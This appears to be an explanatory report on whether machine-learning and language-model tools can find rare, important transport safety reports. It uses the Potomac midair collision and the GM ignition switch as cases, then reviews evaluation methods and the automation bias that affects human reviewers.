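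The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated and reported in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below an aeroplane on a normal approach to that runway. The gap was smaller further out over the water. The collision happened at about 278 feet. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters. The board's chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that this had increased the controller's workload and harmed their performance.

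Radar had recorded many earlier close encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The 15,214 encounters equal 1.6% of airline operations there, and many may have been routine cases in which one pilot had agreed to keep the other aircraft in sight.

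Several organisations held parts of the evidence. ASIAS, the FAA's programme for combining safety data, had access to most of it.

| Evidence | Who held it | What it contained | Why it led to no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar distances | FAA, ASIAS | 15,214 close encounters | Nobody routinely added them up, and the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter |
| Cockpit commands to climb or descend | Airlines, ASIAS | 78 caused by helicopters, 2021–24 | The equipment gives no such commands below about 900 feet |
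| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | Airlines, ASIAS | 85 close calls with helicopters among 16,116 reports, 2020–24 | Reviewers saw no raised collision risk |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA, ASIAS | 26 among 520, 2011–23 | Reviewers saw no raised collision risk |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, ASIAS | 90 among 172,518, 2013–24 | The FAA had no standard way to track collision risk |
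| Reports to NASA's ASRS | Public database | 33 since 1988 | They arrived at a rate of about one a year |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | None near the airport | Nobody filed any |

(The 85 pilots' reports and the 85 closest radar encounters are separate counts that happen to be equal.)

The three sets of reports that pilots and controllers sent to airlines and the FAA included an average of about 28 relevant reports a year, among roughly 19,000 about the airport. Some of the 28 may describe the same event. The radar data contained about 4,700 close encounters a year, so anyone who relied on reports alone would have learned of very few of them.

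ASIAS had noticed some risk near two bridges further from the airport. Closer in, aircraft were too low to receive the cockpit commands that its analysis relied on. A milder cockpit warning works at lower heights, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record it. ASIAS also did not evaluate single events. In 2022 the FAA introduced a review that combined individual encounters with wider data to find weak safeguards. This might have helped, but the FAA withdrew it for revision after three months.

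Individual pilots and controllers understood the danger well. In April 2024 a captain told ASRS about a helicopter about 300 feet below the aircraft on approach and asked for better separation between landing aeroplanes and helicopters on the river. Another pilot had turned at about 400 feet to avoid a helicopter while landing on runway 33. According to AVweb, the NTSB found that the causes included several organisations' failure to identify and address known risks. The FAA closed the relevant part of Route 4 to most traffic soon after the crash and removed it from the charts in March 2025.

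### What software found after the crash

After the collision, the FAA ran an AI categorisation model on the reports of close calls that pilots and controllers had filed. The resulting summary listed sudden manoeuvres after cockpit warnings, complex airspace, poor communication, abandoned landings and evasive action on approaches to runway 33. The software identified the right runway, but only after people had chosen the airport and the kind of event to look for.

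NTSB staff separately read 13 ASRS reports from 2010 to 2024 and found two themes missing from the software's list: controllers handling helicopters and aeroplanes at the same time, and helicopters flying above their permitted height. Both were features of the accident. The staff and the software worked from different reports, so the comparison is not a fair test, but it is still a good reason to have someone read a sample of the original reports before relying on a machine's list of themes.

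Finding the next such airport before an accident is harder. The models the FAA announced in June 2026 are meant to identify places with more problems than normal, so their results depend heavily on how they measure "normal". By one common measure, Reagan National looked safer than average. Aircraft there received 13.9 commands to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. A model trained only on those commands would probably not have flagged the airport.

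### What better screening could have changed

| Failure | Ignition switch | Washington collision | Could better screening have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never filed | Unknown, because the auditors did not examine what GM held back | No Army near-miss reports about the area | No, but radar can reveal events that nobody reports |
| Not picked out | Wrong codes, unread files, 27 of 926 complaints forwarded | Few relevant reports among thousands | Yes |
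| Not connected | Staff treated stalling and air bag failures as separate problems | No one combined the reports with the radar data | Yes, if the software can search all the records |
| Not acted on | A panel rejected a proposal that cited four deaths | The route stayed open despite pilots' warnings | Only indirectly, by giving decision-makers a stronger case |

For the ignition switch, the best opportunity was to connect the reports. Finding more air bag complaints might not have changed the panel's mind in 2007, because its members already had an explanation for them. A group of complaints about knees, keys and dead engines would have been much harder to explain away. Software that compares narratives and ignores the codes might have grouped those complaints. The next section covers researchers' later test of software on the old ignition switch complaints, though even a good result would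 not show whether the panel would have listened.

For Washington, the most useful change would have been a regular count of close encounters by location, which requires no machine learning. Software that reads narratives could then have identified what was going wrong at the locations with the highest counts. This is easier to see in hindsight. If the same count had flagged a hundred other airports, the FAA would still have had to decide which to examine first.

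### Is it safer to have a person read everything?

NHTSA's experience suggests that having a person read every report does not ensure that safety problems are recognized, although many people would feel safer knowing that no program could set a report aside unseen. In 2014 a person looked at every complaint, and nine out of ten went no further. Specialists examined some of the most important documents on the ignition switch much more closely and still missed their meaning.

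The human screener's recall is also unknown, because no one knows how many of the 926 complaints described the defect. The screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3%, while a random 10% sample would have contained about 93. The screener deliberately held back complaints that seemed to fall under existing recalls, which may account for part of the gap.

NHTSA arguably never gave human reading a fair trial, because an untrained person looked at each complaint only once, for less than a minute. The trooper, who also had evidence from reconstructing the crash, found five related complaints by searching NHTSA's public website. Spending five minutes on each complaint would take only about four full-time staff. Software might have done no better. A program trained on NHTSA's old records would have learned from a file that recorded an ignition fault as a headlight problem, and from decisions that gave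 stalling engines low priority.

This reply is persuasive for car complaints. It means a supplier should have to show that its software beats trained readers who have enough time, a much higher standard than beating the process of 2014. A regulator that can afford such readers could keep them and use software to search for connections between reports.

In Washington, committees of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviewed voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, and the controllers' union said the reviews had found no increased risk of a collision. More careful reading might have helped, though people who read long runs of ordinary reports tend to overlook the rare exception. But most of the close encounters were never reported, so no number of readers could have found them in the narratives.

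## Testing whether software finds rare reports

A supplier that wants to show that its software beats careful readers needs a test with known answers. Experts go through a set of old reports and mark the important ones. The software then sorts the same reports without access to the marks, and the regulator counts how many of the important reports the software picked out.

Few published studies test whether software finds rare reports. Most test whether it gives a report the same category as a human coder did. That is useful, but a tool could label every bird-strike report correctly and still set aside the one that exposed an engine fault.

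### How far coders agree

Experts do not always classify reports reliably. *Classification of Aeronautics System Health and Safety Documents*, a paper about reports to ASRS and to airlines, notes that experts often disagree on categories and that the same person has coded the same document differently at different times. Tanguy, Tulechki and colleagues (2016), in *Natural Language Processing for Aviation Safety Reports*, found similar problems in the French aviation authority's database, where coders had put about one in five fuel spills during refuelling under "other" when they should count as ground handling events.

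Siow (2025), in *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models*, describes a workshop where 75 people, many of them accident investigation specialists, discussed in nine groups whether each of eight real cases was an incident or a serious incident. The distinction matters because a country must investigate serious incidents. They were divided on two cases.

A regulator can measure agreement by having two people mark the same reports separately, but the raw percentage is misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose two experts each mark 10 of 10,000 reports as important, and only five of their choices are the same. They agree on 99.9% of the reports, because both left nearly all of them unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

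kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 10 of 10,000 reports at random would agree on about 99.8% of the 10,000. With an observed agreement of 99.9%, kappa is therefore (0.999 − 0.998) ÷ (1 − 0.998), or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa should be calculated for each category. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, two annotators had a kappa of 0.76 overall but only 0.17 on their worst category. A language model agreed with each of them (0.84 and 0.88) more closely than they agreed with each other. This shows that the model's labels were typical, but it doesn't show that they were correct.

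Even a low rate of wrong marks can make a test for rare reports misleading. In the earlier example, 50 of 100,000 reports are important. If the experts who prepare the test recognise 40 of the 50 and wrongly mark 0.1% of the others as important, or about 100 reports, the test has 140 reports marked as important. Software that picked out exactly the right 50 would get a measured recall of 40 out of 140, or 29%, while a worse program that copied the experts' mistakes would score higher.

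A regulator should have at least two experts mark each test report separately and then try to resolve any disagreements. It should publish how often they agreed on the important reports next to the software's score. Reports on which the experts still disagree are worth counting separately, because nobody can fairly call the software wrong about them.

### What an average hides

Suppose a test has 10,000 reports, with 9,980 in four large categories and 20 in a small one. The software correctly labels 95% of the reports in the large categories and none in the small one, so it is right about 94.8% of all reports. Labeling all 20 correctly would have raised that figure by only 0.2 percentage points, to 95.0%.

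Some studies instead use a macro average, which gives every category equal weight. In this example, that average would fall to 76%, and someone would probably ask why. With 37 categories, though, the average would still be 92% if the software scored 95% in 36 of them and 0% in the other.

Many studies also combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 gives a missed report and a false alarm equal weight, which few regulators would accept.

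Tanguy and colleagues provide some of the most useful figures because they report results separately for several categories. They trained 37 yes-or-no classifiers, one per category, on 136,861 French reports, and tested each report with a version that had not been trained on it. The best version had an average F1 of 79%. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Category | Reports | Precision | Recall | Reports not found (approx.) |
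|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic management | 55,614 | 96% | 93% | 3,840 |
| Bird strike | 9,943 | 96% | 93% | 700 |
| System failure, not engine | 9,529 | 80% | 62% | 3,580 |
| Near collision or lost separation | 7,503 | 92% | 85% | 1,150 |
| Engine failure | 2,530 | 72% | 54% | 1,170 |
| Runway excursion | 943 | 88% | 78% | 210 |
| Ground collision | 850 | 60% | 36% | 540 |

Rarity alone does not explain the failures, since runway excursions and ground collisions were about equally rare, but the software found more than twice as large a share of the excursions as of the collisions. The researchers attribute the poor result for ground collisions to rarity, difficulty and inconsistent coding together. They give no separate result for glider towing, the rarest category they mention, which had 46 reports.

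They also suggest that categories with a precision above 95% could go through without human checks, which would free experts for more unusual cases. They support this by noting that some training schemes for human coders require only 75% accuracy. But even at 96.3% precision, human coders had given a different code to about 2,000 of the reports that the software labelled as air traffic events. Some of those were surely the coders' mistakes. The rest were the software's mistakes, which nobody would check under this proposal, and precision doesn't measure how serious they were.

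### Testing for a hazard nobody has seen before

Researchers often divide old reports at random, train the software on most of them and test it on the rest. This measures how well the software handles familiar kinds of events but not how it handles a new kind, because a random split puts examples of every common kind in both the training and test sets. Two accounts of the same event can also end up in different sets.

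In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues object that several studies claiming to predict vehicle recalls split their data at random. This lets the software learn from later complaints and then be tested on earlier ones. For the GM ignition switch, it might easily recognise a complaint from 2003 after learning about knees and keys from complaints made in 2013, which nobody at NHTSA could have read in 2003.

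It is better for the regulator to split the reports by date, training the software on those up to the end of one year and testing it on the next year's. But most of the next year's events will still resemble those in the training reports. A stricter test is to remove every report of one known hazard, such as satellite navigation jamming, train the software on the rest, and see whether it picks out the first few jamming reports. The regulator can repeat this with a dozen past hazards. A large language model's original training data may include accounts of a famous defect, so the best hazards for testing it are those that became public after that training ended.

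The test also has to use text that exists at the time of screening. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, tested software on different records of the same 5,792 cockpit display repairs. The software had to identify which part the workshop had replaced, and its macro-average F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 depending on which record it read. Switching from the customer's report to the technician's, which was written after diagnosis, raised the score by 0.46, much more than any change of model did.

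The same problem affects ASRS data. Each public record has the reporter's narrative and a short synopsis by the analyst who also assigned the main label. Ihshaish and colleagues found that some models did better on the synopsis than on the narrative. A supplier who tests a screening tool on synopses is therefore using text that exists only after an analyst has studied the report.

Their ASRS test was also balanced, with 44,597 reports about aircraft problems and an equal number about other problems. A balanced test is reasonable for comparing records, but its precision does not carry over to live screening. Software with 90% recall and a 10% false-flag rate has 90% precision when half the reports are important, but only 0.4% when 0.05% of them are.

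### Studies of aviation and rail reports

*Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (Jonk, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) tested a transformer, a neural network that interprets each word using the words around it. On 42,446 Canadian reports with 27 possible event categories, its set of categories was exactly right 70% of the time. On 5,937 ASRS reports with 12 human-factors labels, such as confusion and fatigue, its set of labels was exactly right only 20% of the time.

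Limiting the ASRS test to labels with more than 1,000 examples raised the score to only about 30%, so rare labels were not the main problem. The researchers think disagreement among the people who coded the reports is a likely cause. They do not give results for individual categories, so readers cannot tell how the tool did on the rarest ones.

The same researchers also trained a model to write short statements of probable cause from American accident reports. In one example, the official statement listed a wet runway and a gust of wind as causes, but the model's statement included only the wind. It was fluent, and someone who read only that statement would have no reason to suspect an omission.

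New and Wallace (2025), in *Classifying Aviation Safety Reports*, tested how many examples a transformer needs to classify reports. At Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, they used 425 reports from a flight training programme and three categories: skill, airspace and mechanical events. With 60 training examples per category, the macro-average F1 was consistently above 0.90, even with unrelated reports mixed in. The result is encouraging for small organisations because the model ran on one laptop and experts had to label relatively few reports.

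New and Wallace chose categories with plenty of reports, tested 20 reports from each, and left out narratives of fewer than 25 words. Their study therefore has no results for rare categories, and they acknowledge that the method cannot identify previously unknown threats. A regulator cannot leave out short reports, because even a five-word report such as "Brakes failed twice this week" can describe a serious fault.

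Siow built a tool that separates incidents from serious incidents using 61 yes-or-no facts that a person enters. The data came from 475 published investigations, divided at random. The best model was right 77% of the time, while answering "incident" every time would have been right about 60% of the time. Siow does not report recall for serious incidents alone. The data also contain no events that an agency had decided not to investigate.

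At the workshop, the tool's answer differed from the participants' or the investigating agency's in three of the eight cases. Each time, its answer was the less serious class, although in one case the agency had also chosen that class. Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a regulator should check for errors in this direction because they can result in no investigation.

A high accuracy figure can also depend on what counts as a correct answer. *Project AVIAN-S* (Hinson, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reports 89–97% accuracy at labelling human factors in ASRS reports, counting the software as correct if the right label is among its top nine guesses. The software also read only passages of about 25 words that experts had selected from narratives of about 400 words, and finding the relevant passage is a large part of screening. The paper does not report results for individual factors.

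*Analysis of Railway Accidents' Narratives Using Deep Learning* (Heidarysafa, Kowsari and colleagues, 2018) used neural networks to infer the causes of American rail accidents from written reports. The official accident form has 389 codes for these causes. *Learning from text-based close call data* (Hughes, Figueres-Esteban and van Gulijk, 2016) applied language-processing software to close-call reports from British railways. A follow-up in 2018 classified railway hazard reports semi-automatically. A rail regulator would still need to test any tool on its own rare reports.

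### Large language models

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small language model to assign human-factors codes to accounts of light aircraft accidents. Training raised the share of accounts given exactly the right set of codes from 4% to 18%. The trained model scored 88% on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, so a supplier could quote either 18% or 88% for the same model.

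Three of the categories had too few real examples, so the researchers had another language model write synthetic accident accounts for training. These accounts may help software learn the typical wording of a rare category, but they cannot supply details of a hazard that nobody has described. Siow also tried artificial examples made by interpolating between real cases, and accuracy fell slightly.

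Ahmadi and colleagues used only real accounts in the test, but they had only about 100, roughly a tenth of which were added from the three rare categories. Ten or so rare reports are too few to measure recall. If software finds nine out of ten, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

*Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tested six language models on sorting situations into nominal, warning and hazard. The best macro-average F1 was 0.83. One small model, Mistral-7B, had an F1 of 0.45 for hazards when it reasoned step by step without examples. When the researchers added examples to the prompt, its F1 for hazards fell to zero, meaning it identified no hazards correctly. Even a small change that usually looks like an improvement can stop a model from finding the most dangerous cases, so a regulator should repeat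 the test for rare reports after every change to the prompt.

Much stronger models are now available and would probably do better on both tasks, but it is unclear how much better they would do on the rarest reports. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Analytic Methods for Aviation Accident Research* (2025), which covers 87 papers, lists unbalanced data among the subjects that still need research.

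### Looking for unusual complaint rates

Jones and colleagues, from Georgetown University and the company DrivePulse, look for groups of complaints instead of judging each complaint separately. Their method needs no examples of past defects.

1. For each combination of vehicle and component, such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and its electrical system, count the complaints in the past 12 months.
2. Compare the vehicle's share of complaints with a norm for that component. Multiply the standardised difference by the logarithm of the number of complaints, so that a difference based on very few complaints counts for little.
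3. Convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is average.
4. Take the average over 180 days, and flag the combination if a statistical test shows with 99% confidence that this average is above 0.65.
5. Merge flagged periods that are less than a year apart into one "event", and drop events that average fewer than three complaints.

The formula printed in step 2 probably contains a slip in the notation, which matters to anyone who wants to reproduce this. If engines account for 15% of all complaints but 30% of the complaints about one model, comparing the two figures shows that the model has unusually many engine complaints. The printed formula instead compares 15% with the model's share of all engine complaints, which might be 2%. That comparison would make nearly every vehicle look better than average.

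The 99% figure does not mean that only one flag in a hundred is false. Each daily value covers the previous 12 months, so consecutive values are based on almost the same complaints, and the 180 values are far from independent. The method also runs the test on thousands of combinations.

The method detected 15,811 events, of which 15,490 came from NHTSA complaints and the rest from two online forums. Half of the NHTSA events involved eight complaints or fewer. The researchers tested whether the method would have given an early warning for 24 models that GM recalled over ignition switches. It detected events before the recall for 19 of them, on average 7.4 years earlier. It would have flagged the Saturn Ion in May 2004 and the Cobalt in June 2006, the latter 17 months before NHTSA's panel turned down an investigation.

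#### How many false alarms?

The study gives no false-alarm rate, on the grounds that nobody has checked most of the events and many complaints concern poor quality rather than safety. But the workload can be estimated. The NHTSA events average roughly 530 a year over about 29 years, or ten a week. By comparison, NHTSA recently opened 38 investigations in a year. Since an event lasts 798 days on average, more than 1,100 would be open at any one time.

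A team can manage to review ten new events a week, but a flag on the Cobalt in 2006 would have been one of hundreds that year, and someone would have had to see why it deserved more attention than the others.

#### What did hindsight contribute?

The researchers already knew when they searched that the ignition switch was defective. They took events involving the models GM had recalled and kept those in the electrical category whose summary contained the word "ignition". This left 37 events, including some from after the recall. An analyst in 2006 would have had no reason to choose that word. Some of the summaries described general electrical trouble, which may have had nothing to do with the switch.

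Later information may also have affected the results. A language model wrote each summary from all the complaints in an event, and some events lasted for years. In the summary of a long event, the word "ignition" could have come from complaints made after the recall was in the news. The minimum of three complaints applies to the average over the whole event, so a group that started small might not have qualified on its official start date.

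The researchers emphasize that 62% of the early events fell between 2001 and 2007, when they say GM knew of the defect. But elsewhere in the paper they date GM's knowledge to 2004–2005, so an event from 2001 cannot support their argument.

The Cobalt result is the most convincing because that event was short, with 29 complaints over 12 months. A fairer test would apply the same search to similar models without the defect. If many of them also had electrical events that mentioned the ignition, the 79% success rate would be much weaker evidence for the method. Running the method forward from 2000, using only the complaints available on each date, would show how many other flags analysts would have had to examine first.

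### Finding reports unlike any before

Anomaly detection looks for reports that differ from earlier ones. Software turns each narrative into a long list of numbers, so that narratives with similar meanings have similar numbers, and flags a report whose numbers are far from those of all the others. Clustering uses the same distances to group similar reports without a fixed list of codes, so a new hazard might appear as a small new group.

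Unusual writing is much more common than unusual hazards. Hinson and colleagues found that about 40% of the distinct words in their ASRS narratives were not in a standard dictionary, many of them abbreviations or misspellings. An anomaly detector might therefore flag a badly typed account of a bird strike and miss a new hazard described in familiar words.

Small groups of reports can also disappear inside large ones. Jonk and colleagues used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, to sort 54,410 American accident reports into 40 topics. Specialists could make sense of 32 of the topics. When they checked 65 reports, the top topic fitted 71% of them. But with an average of about 1,360 reports per topic, a new hazard with eight reports would almost certainly not get its own topic.

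Tanguy and colleagues also had mixed results with topic models. Their more practical tool takes a report that has caught an expert's attention and finds earlier reports like it. Several French safety experts were already using it by 2016. It could help with cases like the ignition switch, where the evidence was spread across different codes, but somebody has to notice one of the reports before the tool can find the others.

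A simpler approach is to watch the "other" category, since growth there can be a sign that the code list is out of date. Jones and colleagues found that events coded as "other or unknown" rose sharply from about 2015. Most of them involved software, sensors and electronic modules failing together, which the older component codes did not describe well.

These studies show that the groupings often make sense to experts. They do not measure how soon a tool would have found a new hazard, or how many useless alerts staff would have read first. The test that removes a known hazard from the training data could measure both.

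### Why confidence scores fail on the unfamiliar

A model's confidence score is based on the reports it was trained on. In a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, a word that never appeared in training has no weight. If a complaint uses a new technical term for a failed part, the software ignores the term and scores the report on the remaining words, such as "dealer" and "highway". It can therefore give a confident score without using the only new information in the report.

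Transformers handle new words better, but they still interpret those words using patterns learned in training. Some classifiers score each label separately, so all the scores can be low. This is safer than forcing the scores to add up to 100%, though a new kind of report may still get a high score.

A regulator can check whether the software's confidence scores are reliable by comparing them with how often its labels are correct. If the software is 95% confident about a group of reports, about 95% of those labels should be correct. But this average can hide failures on unfamiliar reports. Suppose the software gives 1,000 reports a score of 95%. It labels 98% of the 950 familiar reports correctly, but only 40% of the 50 unfamiliar ones. Overall, about 951 of the 1,000 labels are correct, so the scores look almost perfect.

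The studies by Jonk, New and Wallace, Siow, and Hinson and their colleagues do not check scores in this way. A regulator that wants software to close high-confidence reports should therefore ask for results on hazards left out of training, not only on ordinary reports.

### What drug regulators have learned

Drug regulators have spent decades looking for rare signals in reports of suspected side effects. They have a standard calculation similar to the complaint-rate method, called the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose 8 of 200 complaints about one car model mention burns, compared with 150 of 75,000 about all other models. The shares are 4% and 0.2%, so the ratio is 20. By a common rule of thumb, a result is a possible signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests the difference is not just chance.

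A high ratio does not prove that a drug caused a reaction, so specialists still read the individual reports and look for other explanations. Publicity can raise the ratio because people report more of what they have heard about. Many reports about one well-known problem can also raise the norm and hide a weaker signal, an effect called masking. In aviation data, reports of navigation jamming could mask other navigation faults.

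Two practices from drug safety would be especially useful in transport. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of serious reactions that deserve attention even if there is only one report, so its reviewers do not depend on ratios alone. Researchers also test their methods on both known side effects and pairs of drugs and reactions they believe are unrelated. The unrelated pairs let them estimate the false-alarm rate, which is missing from the ignition switch study.

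The comparison with drug reports works best for car complaints, which name a vehicle and a component much as a drug report names a medicine and a reaction. It is weaker for aviation and rail reports, where a new hazard may have no agreed name and the important detail may appear only in the narrative.

### How much evidence comes from live use?

No published study appears to count the important reports that screening software has set aside in a transport regulator's live system. The recall figures for French reports were measured on categories in old data, and the early warnings for the ignition switch come from a reconstruction. Any estimate of how many important reports a regulator would miss by using such tools is an inference from these tests, and it could be too high or too low.

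Ricketts, Barry and colleagues (2023), in *A Scoping Literature Review of Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 61 papers and found that many focused on computed accuracy and would benefit from real-world trials. Some of the tools are already in use, so airlines and authorities may have the data for such trials.

NHTSA's text filter could not read GM's .docx files, which is probably still the clearest documented software failure in a regulator's live system. A test on old reports would not have revealed this problem, because those reports were in a format the filter could read.

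## How reviewers err when software goes first

How much a human check makes up for the weaknesses of screening software depends first on which reports the reviewer sees. A reviewer who sees only flagged reports, however skilled, cannot catch one that the software wrongly left unflagged.

In the earlier example of 100,000 reports a year, the software flags 5,043, including 45 of the 50 important ones. If reviewers recognise 90% of those 45, they find 40 or 41, and overall recall falls from 90% to 81%:

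overall recall = software's recall × reviewers' recall = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The reviewers are still useful because they remove most of the 4,998 false alarms. But in this arrangement they cannot raise recall. Perfect reviewers would leave it at 90%, and reviewers who recognised 70% of the correctly flagged reports would lower it to 63%.

The same reviewers and software would do much better if the reviewers read every report without seeing the software's flags, and the regulator followed up every report that either picked out. The regulator would then lose an important report only if both missed it. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 1% of the important reports, so recall would be 99%. In practice, recall would be lower because some reports are hard for both. The reviewers would also have to read 400 reports a day instead of 20.

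The 90% figure for reviewers is an assumption. Psychologists have found several ways in which people get worse at checking when they work with software or when what they are looking for is rare. Most of the experiments used X-rays, baggage scans or simulated cockpits. No published experiment seems to have tested safety analysts reading occurrence reports, so a regulator has to judge how far each finding applies to this work.

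### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion, for example by accepting the code "turbulence" for a report about a faulty flap. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it.

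*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

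The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. (Skitka's discussion puts their accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59%.)

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for the others. A regulator that tracked only average accuracy could likewise see its reviewers improve even as they got worse at their main job, noticing the software's mistakes.

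If reviewers did see all 100,000 reports, with the software's flags visible, and noticed unflagged problems at the students' rate of 59%, they would find about three of the five important reports the software missed. That is probably optimistic, because the students had six unannounced events to find among 100, while the reviewers would have five among nearly 95,000.

Blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors, since the students thought, on average, that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar pattern among expert mammogram readers using software that marks suspicious areas. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for others, and it did harm even where readers said they mistrusted it.

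Alberdi and colleagues suggest three ways this can happen. A reader may stop searching too early, treat the lack of a mark as evidence that nothing is wrong, or demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on an unmarked area. False alarms can also do damage, because people spend time working out why the software raised them and have less time for the important reports. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, notes that people under time pressure relied more on automation in some studies and less in others.

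The students' error rates may not apply directly to safety experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it had experts doing tasks that matched their own work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the answer. The size of the bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Experienced analysts with enough time would probably do better than the students, although the mammogram readers were also experts.

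#### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka tested some common remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, or telling students during training that they must verify each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

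The second person in this experiment shared a screen with the first and also had multiplication problems to solve. Two experts who read the same report separately might do better. But the results are a reason not to rely on a written rule that staff must check the software's output. Training about automation bias may help reviewers reject wrong codes, but there is less reason to expect it to help them find reports the software missed.

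### Anchoring on a proposed code or risk class

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who starts from the software's proposal of "other injuries" may ask only whether that answer is acceptable, and not what kind of accident the event could have become, as they would if they started from the narrative.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that closely resembles the checking of proposed codes. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants saw a figure "according to the AI" on each screen and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

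| Type of error in the suggestion | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so participants did not have to remember them. A wrong airport code in a safety report is like a wrong digit, because a reviewer can check it against the text. A wrong key risk area is more like a broken rule, because the reviewer has to understand both the event and the classification scheme to notice it. Reviewers may therefore be better at catching wrong airport codes than wrong key risk areas, even though the risk areas matter more.

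Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment did not measure how many mistakes people make without them, and the 31% may largely reflect a difficult task. The participants were also online workers rather than trained coders. Training may not prevent such mistakes, though. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

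Beck and colleagues also varied the conditions of the task. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer suggestions, both good and bad. A regulator that asks for a written reason only when staff change a proposed risk class creates the same incentive to accept. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, so a short demonstration of the software's faults may not make people more careful. People with favourable views of AI accepted more of the wrong suggestions, so staff who volunteer to run a new tool may miss more of its errors.

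Longer answers from language models are harder to study. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from GPT-4. In one, participants could research the answers online, and some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The paper concludes that it is hard to give useful help to people judging a system they know is usually right. People who review machine-written summaries of safety reports are in much the same position.

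#### Judging first

The most promising remedy for anchoring is to have people decide before they see the software's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, this reduces over-reliance. A reviewer of a safety report would read the original narrative and enter a code and a risk class before seeing the software's proposal.

Asking reviewers to judge a report before they see the software's result can become a formality. Alberdi and colleagues describe how a mammogram reader might leave a borderline case alone at first because the software's marks are still to come. The system should therefore save the reviewer's first answer, and a second person should review the report if the reviewer later lowers its risk class to match the software's.

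Saved answers also make it possible to measure anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a method from an earlier review, counting the cases where a person was right at first and then switched to the software's wrong answer. Suppose reviewers code 200 reports and get 160 right. After seeing the software's proposals, they correct 25 mistakes but change eight right answers to wrong ones, leaving 177 right. The software has helped on balance, but the regulator may still decide against using it if three of those eight reports concerned serious events.

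Agreement between reviewers is poor evidence that a label is correct if both saw the software's proposed label first. Beck and colleagues point out that such agreement can make labels look better than they are. Experts who label reports to test the software should therefore never see its labels beforehand.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

Many tools can explain their suggestions, and these explanations can increase reviewers' over-reliance on the software, as *Trusting the Tool* notes in its summary of earlier work. But they reduce over-reliance when checking the software's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

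A tool that proposes "turbulence" could highlight the words "moderate turbulence" in the narrative, and the reviewer could confirm in two seconds that they are there. In the earlier example of the aircraft that rolled when its flaps extended, the words would have been there, but confirming them would not have helped. The important sentence was the one reporting the same roll on Tuesday in smooth air, and highlighting other words draws the reviewer's attention away from it.

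Explanations are likely to be weakest for reports the software sets aside. The software can justify a code by pointing to a passage, but it can justify setting a report aside only by showing that no passage matters. A reviewer has to read the whole narrative to check that, so the explanation saves no time.

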